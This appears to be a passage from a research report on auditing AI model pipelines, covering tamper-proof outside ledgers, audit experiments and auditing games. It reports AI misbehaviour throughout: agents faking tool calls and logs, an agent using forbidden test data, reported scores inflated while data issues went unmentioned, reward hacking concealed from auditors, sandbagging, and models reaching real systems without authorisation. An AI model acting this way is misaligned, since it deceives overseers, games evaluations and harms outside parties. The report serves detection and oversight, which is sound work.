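Agents may also try to influence the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The risk is greater in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents rewrite the code that produces their logs.

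### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues next asked whether readers could spot a false log. They recorded 140 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 14 software tasks in five harnesses. From these they made 115 pairs, each containing an original record and a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. The alterations were subtle enough that a strong model couldn't reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both side by side. Three models and a panel of human volunteers then judged the records one at a time.

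| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful reader, though it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more but also wrongly flagged about 40% of the originals.

The models were much better at identifying the software fault, which they named correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. Each model also had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether each passage rested on more than the agent's own words. Compared with the researchers' labels, the models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditing agent might therefore reach a correct conclusion but misstate how well the record supports it.

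Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged all 14 that contained the added sentence. It flagged seven of the 14 that lacked a reply, but this is weak evidence that it noticed the omissions, because it also flagged five of 13 honest records.

### A second ledger outside the harness

The remedy in *Hearsay* is an outside ledger, a second record that the harness doesn't write. Whatever the harness puts in its own log, it has to send requests to the model and act on the computer, and the ledger records both. All traffic to and from the model passes through a separate program that copies every request and reply. Another program records each process that starts on the computer, whether it succeeded, and each file that changes. Both programs write to a database in which the harness can't change or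 delete entries.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions:

```
in the ledger but not in the log   →   the harness left it out
in the log but not in the ledger   →   the harness invented or changed it
```

Each log format needs its own rules for splitting the file into comparable pieces, which take 15 to 26 lines of code. The program also needs a list of exceptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines.

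| Test | Alterations caught | Unaltered records flagged as containing inventions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing false records as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses, new records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third test is the most convincing because the team committed its rules and exceptions to its code repository before the records existed. The program raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries. Its search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these findings were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. In the second test, the team wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 originals, so a company should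 expect to spend time adjusting the rules to each harness before relying on them.

To check that the rule could also raise an alarm, the team compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the program flagged all 199.

The computer side of the ledger matters when a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log. In 14 further runs, the team had a harness replace a failed test's output with a passing result before the model saw it. The model traffic and the log then both contained the false result, but the ledger's record of processes still showed that the test had failed. The ledger exposed the deception in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs.

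Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write 100 false entries that would escape detection, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught 65 of them, and the other 35 all exploited the same weakness. The team fixed it with a one-line change after the first round. The repaired rules caught all 50 entries in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

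The ledger needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, but the team stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each version.

### What the ledger doesn't cover

The ledger records what the model wrote, but not whether it was true. If an agent falsely reports that all tests passed and the harness copies the message correctly, the log and the ledger will match. An auditor still has to compare the agent's claims with its recorded actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector for this purpose. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and about 91% of its alarms on the claims they had labelled were correct. The detector depends on an accurate log, so it and the ledger work best together.

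The program also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger records only whether the process succeeded, and someone could alter the output's details undetected.

The design assumes that the operator, who runs the system and its database, is honest. But the operator can't easily alter the copies of model calls that the model's provider keeps. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the third test, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. A company that wants this protection should confirm before the search which calls the provider will store, and for how long.

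The experiments covered five harnesses, one operator and 14 software tasks of at most seven minutes each. None involved training a model on many machines over several days, with crashes and restarts. The comparison should also work for longer tasks, but the list of legitimate exceptions would probably grow.

### Outside accounts for a model pipeline

Much of what a pipeline does already passes through other systems, so a company doesn't have to build all of this from scratch. The job scheduler starts every training run, the storage system supplies the data and receives the weights, and the model provider handles the agent's requests. Each can keep a record that the agent has no permission to edit.

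| Who keeps the account | What it can record | What it could expose in the example | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Each job's number, start, end, outcome and processors | A 41st run, or a reported run that never took place | What the job computed |
| Storage system | Each file read or written, with the account, time and digest | A third dataset that the script never declared | Whether the data affected the weights |
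| Model provider | Each request to the agent's model and each reply | A reply missing from the log, or scores that the agent saw before choosing settings | Anything the agent's scripts did without calling the model |

The lineage record and the scheduler's job list should be checked against each other in both directions. If the scheduler lists 43 training jobs and the lineage record lists 40 runs, three jobs are missing from the record, and they may be crashed attempts or unwanted candidates. If the record contains a score for candidate 14 but the scheduler ran no test of that candidate, the score has no known source. The storage system and the lineage record should both use the scheduler's job numbers so that entries can be matched.

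An outside record helps only if the agent can't bypass it. In the third test, Dai and colleagues let the harness connect only to the program that recorded its traffic, and gave each part of the ledger its own database account. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The equivalent for a pipeline is to make the scheduler the only way to get a GPU and the storage system the only source of training data. If a job reads a copy of dataset B from a local disk, the storage log won't show it. The agent's credentials should let it submit jobs and read approved files, but not change the scheduler's history or turn off the storage log.

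A fixed program should make the comparison, since the readers in *Hearsay* missed so many alterations. The company should write the list of acceptable differences, such as automatic restarts, before the search begins. Otherwise someone could excuse a mismatch by adding an exception afterwards.

How independent these accounts need to be depends on whom the auditor distrusts. If the auditor suspects that the agent misreported its work, accounts from the company's own scheduler and storage system are enough, provided the agent can't administer those systems. If the company itself might hide runs, the auditor needs accounts from other organisations, such as the cloud provider that ran the jobs and the provider of the agent's model.

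## What auditors find when they use the records

An audit often starts with a complaint about a model's behaviour and works backwards to the cause. Suppose customers report that the example company's assistant gives the time limit for returning goods as 60 days, when it is 30. Every signature on the model is valid. The auditor has the lineage graph, the candidates' saved test answers and whatever weights the company kept.

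### From a complaint to a cause

The auditor first stops the pipeline from deleting old checkpoints, then confirms which model file is in use for customers. If its digest isn't c83f..., the complaint concerns some other model, such as a quantized copy. The fault might also be in the assistant's system prompt or the order system it consults, rather than in the weights. To rule these out, the auditor removes both and asks the model 200 questions about returns, and it gives the wrong limit in 31 answers.

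Next, the auditor follows the graph backwards and puts the same questions to P, to run 27's checkpoints and to two rejected candidates. The results, with invented values, might be:

| Model | Share of fine-tuning examples from B | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model P | None | 1 |
| Run 27 at step 500 | 30% | 19 |
| Run 27 at step 1,000 (candidate 27) | 30% | 31 |
| Candidate 8 | 10% | 11 |
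| Candidate 33 | 50% | 54 |

The fault is almost absent from P and grows during run 27, so it probably entered during fine-tuning. Among the rejected candidates, whose settings varied, models trained on more examples from dataset B give the wrong limit more often. But their runs also took fewer examples from A, which contains real conversations with the right limit. The models may therefore have learned the wrong limit from B, or seen too few examples from A to learn the right one.

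Retraining can separate these explanations. The auditor searches B, finds 140 sample answers that mention 60 days, removes them and repeats run 27 with the same code and settings. For comparison, the auditor repeats the run with 140 randomly chosen rows removed instead. The auditor trains each version with three random seeds. The six runs take about 127 GPU-hours, or 15% of the compute used in the original search. If only the models trained without the 60-day answers give the right limit, those answers caused the fault. If all six models still give the wrong limit, the auditor has to look in the graph again for another cause.

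In AutoLR, each accepted candidate becomes the baseline for later experiments, so a released model may have many ancestors. To find where a fault began, an auditor can test the middle version, discard the half of the chain that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions, provided that the fault stays once it appears. The method works badly for a fault that builds up gradually.

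### Finding every descendant

Once the auditor knows the cause, a forward search lists everything it may have reached:

```
affected = {the 140 rows}
repeat until nothing new appears:
    add every step that used an affected artifact
    add every artifact that an affected step generated
```

In an automated pipeline, this search can return almost everything. If the agent reads old scores before it plans a new search, every model in the new search becomes a descendant of B, even if none of them trained on it. The auditor therefore has to sort the results by what each model received:

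| Descendant | What it received | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Weights trained on the 140 rows | Withdraw it and restore the previous release |
| A 4-bit copy on customers' devices | Converted weights | Send a replacement to every recorded recipient |
| The other 39 candidates | Weights trained on B | Stop the pipeline from using them as parents |
| A Spanish version fine-tuned from the release | Inherited weights | Suspend it, test it and retrain if necessary |
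| A smaller model trained on the release's answers | Generated text | Suspend it and test for other traits too |
| Next month's candidates | Settings chosen after reading the old scores | Test them, and recall only those with the fault |

The smaller model needs the wider tests because of subliminal learning, which can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it.

A short test can't clear a descendant. If a model gives the wrong limit in 1% of its answers, 20 questions will probably miss the fault, while 300 give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

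```
1 − 0.99²⁰  ≈ 0.18
1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95
```

The recall also covers only recorded descendants. To find others, the company would need to test models' weights or outputs for similarity.

### Altered claims in three research records

An auditor may have the right records and still miss the error. *DiscoveryAgent* measured this with the records of three AI systems that had each built a program to classify variable stars: DiscoveryAgent itself, a research system called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. The experimenters took 50 claims from each system's report and altered 25 to exaggerate the results. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them.

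DiscoveryAgent's record stores each request, its result and the code at that time, along with a running summary of the findings. Kosmos supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. The coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and results.

The experimenters scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were really altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

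```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record but 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the low score means the auditor let most of the altered claims pass. Its scores with the other two systems' records were lower than with DiscoveryAgent's, and fell further when it ran on a weaker model.

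Auditors missed errors in those two records because the evidence, though logged, was hard to find. The altered Kosmos report gave the data's coverage in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed this, because the dataset summary only pointed to another file with the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the experimenters deleted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to select the model and to compute its final score. Without that warning, a reader wouldn't know to correct for best-of-N inflation. All three auditors missed the deletion, because the evidence was spread across several experiments with no links between them.

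The result favours structured records, but the team was testing its own system against two that weren't designed for this kind of audit. The experimenters altered only the reports, so the score of 0.965 applies to false reports about a truthful record. An auditor could do much worse with the kind of falsified log that *Hearsay* tested.

The team also ran a study in which eight people each had an hour to find errors in a research paper. The team had generated the paper from one of the system's runs and then added mistakes to it. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question.

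| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Average planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

With only four people in each group, one or two skilled reviewers could account for much of this difference. The study also changed the records and the AI assistance together, so it can't show what people would find with the checkpoints alone. Findings that didn't match a planted error may still have been correct, because the generated paper may have contained other mistakes.

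The reviewers sometimes corrected the audit agent. In one session, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency but withdrew its objection after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

### A rollback and a bad definition

An audit agent also used these records to find a leak that nobody had planted. In one run, DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function, and it had been told to avoid the test data. The audit agent found that the model used stored predictions, traced them to a download of held-out test data, and identified the round in which it happened.

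DiscoveryAgent saves its whole state as it works, so the team restarted it from the checkpoint saved at the end of round 5. For the rerun, they blocked specific web addresses and isolated the system's files. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

Deleting the downloaded file might not have been enough. The agent could have used the leaked data to choose a method or a hypothesis, and a lineage graph may not record that kind of influence. Going back to a state from before the download removes these effects along with the file, but the later work has to be repeated. The example company would need to save the agent's notes and instructions together with the weights, because restoring the weights alone would leave the agent's memory of the leak in place.

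Another error was harder to find because it was recorded accurately. In a genetics project, the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. In round 3, it grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as one family. This grouping makes no biological sense and undermined the round's conclusion, but it came to light only in a later audit. The files would all have matched their digests, so only someone who questioned how the agent had defined paralogs could have found the mistake.

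Audits can also weaken a claim without finding an error in the record. The same project had reported that one class of genes was especially promising for drug development. When the team used audit agents to repeat the analysis, the effect shrank substantially after they adjusted for how thoroughly other scientists had already studied each gene.

### Papers compared with logs and code

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* made a similar comparison with two research systems that its authors hadn't built. A classifier running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for four kinds of fault. For each kind, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. Where real examples were scarce, they added the fault to existing projects and edited the logs to match.

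| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless to auditors, with results close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Logs and code helped most with leaks, probably because the code shows which data the training script reads.

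Even with everything available, the classifier flagged 30% of the sound projects. This would be a bigger problem in practice, where faults are likely to be rarer than in the experiment. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, the classifier would flag 78 of them at the measured rates, along with 270 of the 900 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Current models would probably do better than one from 2025, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than the exact percentages.

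The researchers also ran a test that a pipeline's owner could copy. They reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set without telling the AI systems, so a valid method couldn't score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Three runs of a system called The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had used only part of the data or made its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

The example company could put 50 deliberately wrong answers into the key for a 1,000-question test. A candidate that gives many of these wrong answers probably had access to the key. The company would exclude these 50 questions from the real score.

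### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams uncovered this. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game can't show which of the two mattered more.

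Later auditing games have mostly tested what auditors can find without training records. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

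The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Average success across all the tools also depended on how the target had learned its behaviour, ranging from 51.3% for models that learned from documents describing the behaviour, the easiest group, to 22.2% for those that learned from example conversations, the hardest.

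Many of these cases would have been easy if the investigator had seen the training data. In the hardest group, half of the 6,000 conversations used to train the behaviour demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one demonstration, though a subtle one might not stand out. Real faults rarely affect half of a dataset, so seeing the data would usually help less.

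One tool recovered some of the missing information from the model itself by making the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Some targets gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent used the tool on these targets, they wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

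Earlier research cited in *AuditBench* used the parent model in a similar way, comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This revealed the subject of the training data more accurately than questioning the model did. An auditor needs the right parent to make this comparison, and that is one of the simplest things for a lineage record to supply.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a harder task. Two of the five models were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests, and the other three had odd but harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors didn't know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified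 two correctly.

The auditors' best method was to train a model briefly on one correct answer. This restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the honest ones, so it was unreliable as a test. The sandbagging models were hardest to detect when their makers had trained them to imitate a weaker model's outputs. A truthful record of that training would have named the weaker model as a teacher and given the auditors a strong clue, but a developer who wanted to deceive them would leave that out. The game had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so its results can't be used to estimate a general detection rate.

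*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studied how well auditors could estimate a fairness gap, the difference in a model's performance between groups of people. More test data and computing power helped considerably, but deeper access to the model made only a slight difference. The study left testing access to weights and training data for future work.

In the released model's invented model card, the gap between English and Spanish questions is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The margin is that wide largely because only 250 of the questions were Spanish. Records could help explain the gap, but more questions would do more to measure it precisely. With 1,000 Spanish questions, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

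### Where the goblins came from

In these games, someone had planted the behaviour and knew the answer, but a developer investigating its own model has no known answer to check against. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated responses.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit didn't seem alarming at the time, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

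The investigators first looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

They then examined data from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes many answers and receives a score, or reward, for each. With help from the company's coding agent, Codex, they compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers with creature words.

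This reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, so the investigators still had to explain the goblins that appeared without it. They tracked mentions with and without the personality during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. They also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which models produce the rewarded words, later training reuses those outputs, and the next model produces the words more often.

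The investigators needed answers generated during the training run, with the score each reward gave them. A list of datasets and settings would not have been enough. A pipeline would lose this information if it saved only a total score at each step, or if it mixed model-written answers into a new dataset without recording which model wrote them.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing, but the published account doesn't include the most direct test, training an otherwise identical model without the reward. The company removed the reward and also filtered creature words from its training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, that will support the explanation, although it won't separate the effects of the two changes.

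### A search through 481 million transcripts

A company can also miss an incident by searching the wrong part of its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

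The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with the research group METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years.

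The tests were supposed to run offline, so a record of their intended settings would have misdirected the search. A separate log of actual network connections would probably have led to the right transcripts sooner. For training jobs, the storage system's log serves the same purpose.

### Causes spread over many examples

The refund fault was fairly easy to trace because the responsible rows mentioned 60 days. Other faults may have no such marker. If dataset B contains 20,000 sample answers, testing each one by retraining without it would take 20,000 runs and about 424,000 GPU-hours, 500 times as many as the original search used.

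If a single row causes the fault, the auditor can retrain on half the data at a time and keep the half that produces the fault. About 15 rounds would isolate the row. But if 2,000 rows each contribute a little, both halves will produce a weaker version of the fault, and the search will never narrow to a manageable number of rows.

Training data attribution estimates how much each example influenced a behaviour, as FG-Trac does with gradient scores, and so avoids most of the retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies attribution to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The researchers trained models on different selections of 5% of the harmful examples. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%. Examples with the same "harmful" label can differ greatly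 in effect. An auditor could use attribution to decide which rows to remove first, but should still confirm the choice by retraining without them.

Part of the cause may predate the company's records. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for links between insecure code in the training data and harmful answers on other subjects. It cites research that traced features associated with emergent misalignment to documents from a model's original training. If the same were true of candidate 27, the company would need P's training data to find those documents.

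A clean screening result in the record does not prove that a dataset is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Relying on AI auditors

Even a single agent can leave more material than a person can comfortably check. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov et al., 2026) publishes the record of one agent that worked on mathematical proofs for about ten hours. The agent made 949 tool calls and produced 640,000 tokens of output, half of them reasoning. That is roughly 480,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read.

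The agent also kept a register of 13 approaches and their status, so a reader could reconstruct why it had pursued or abandoned each one. Viswanathan and colleagues still found that following the work took substantial review. The agent had repeated one incorrect explanation before correcting it, and had announced a new result but later removed it because an existing one was stronger. The researchers could rely on the proof checker Lean to check the final theorems, and on an expert to confirm that each formal statement meant what the paper claimed. An auditor has no comparable program for checking that a trained model behaves well, and so has to rely more on the record.

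Auditors will therefore rely on other AI models to read most of the record, and these models can overlook evidence available to them. In *AuditBench*, the agent did not use its text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, the transcript summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. Some tools made the results worse by producing false leads. The agent was a fairly small model, so stronger ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

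*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors can also draw different things out of a model depending on the context they receive, including their instructions. In one condition, the auditor could sample transcripts of the target's earlier work and use a passage's identifier to retrieve any text the display had cut off. This keeps the reading manageable without hiding anything, but the auditor has to decide which passages to open.

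The audit should therefore have its own record of the auditor's model, its instructions, the files it opened and the questions it couldn't settle. The company can also measure how much the auditor misses by planting errors in a copy of the record, as the DiscoveryAgent team did in its reports. If the auditor finds 15 of 20 planted errors, it probably misses about a quarter of similar real ones. The result is weak evidence about kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. Using a different company's model as a second auditor would help catch some of those, unless both models miss the same ones.

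### Faults that spread before the audit ends

An audit can take longer than making the next model. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblin habit. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested the new model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. By then, the investigation had been going on and off since the previous November. A pipeline that released a version every five hours, as Cursor's can, would produce about 700 versions in five months.

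Goblins did little damage, but Anthropic's fourth incident involved unauthorised access to a real system. The company discovered it seven months later, when it could notify those affected but could not undo the access.

A company can limit the spread of a fault by acting before it knows the cause. As soon as the auditor confirms the refund fault, the company can stop the pipeline from using candidate 27 as a parent or a teacher, and quarantine its descendants until they pass the 300-question test. This works only if the program that launches new runs checks the lineage graph first. A false alarm wastes time, so the company should decide beforehand who can impose a quarantine and what evidence is needed to lift it.
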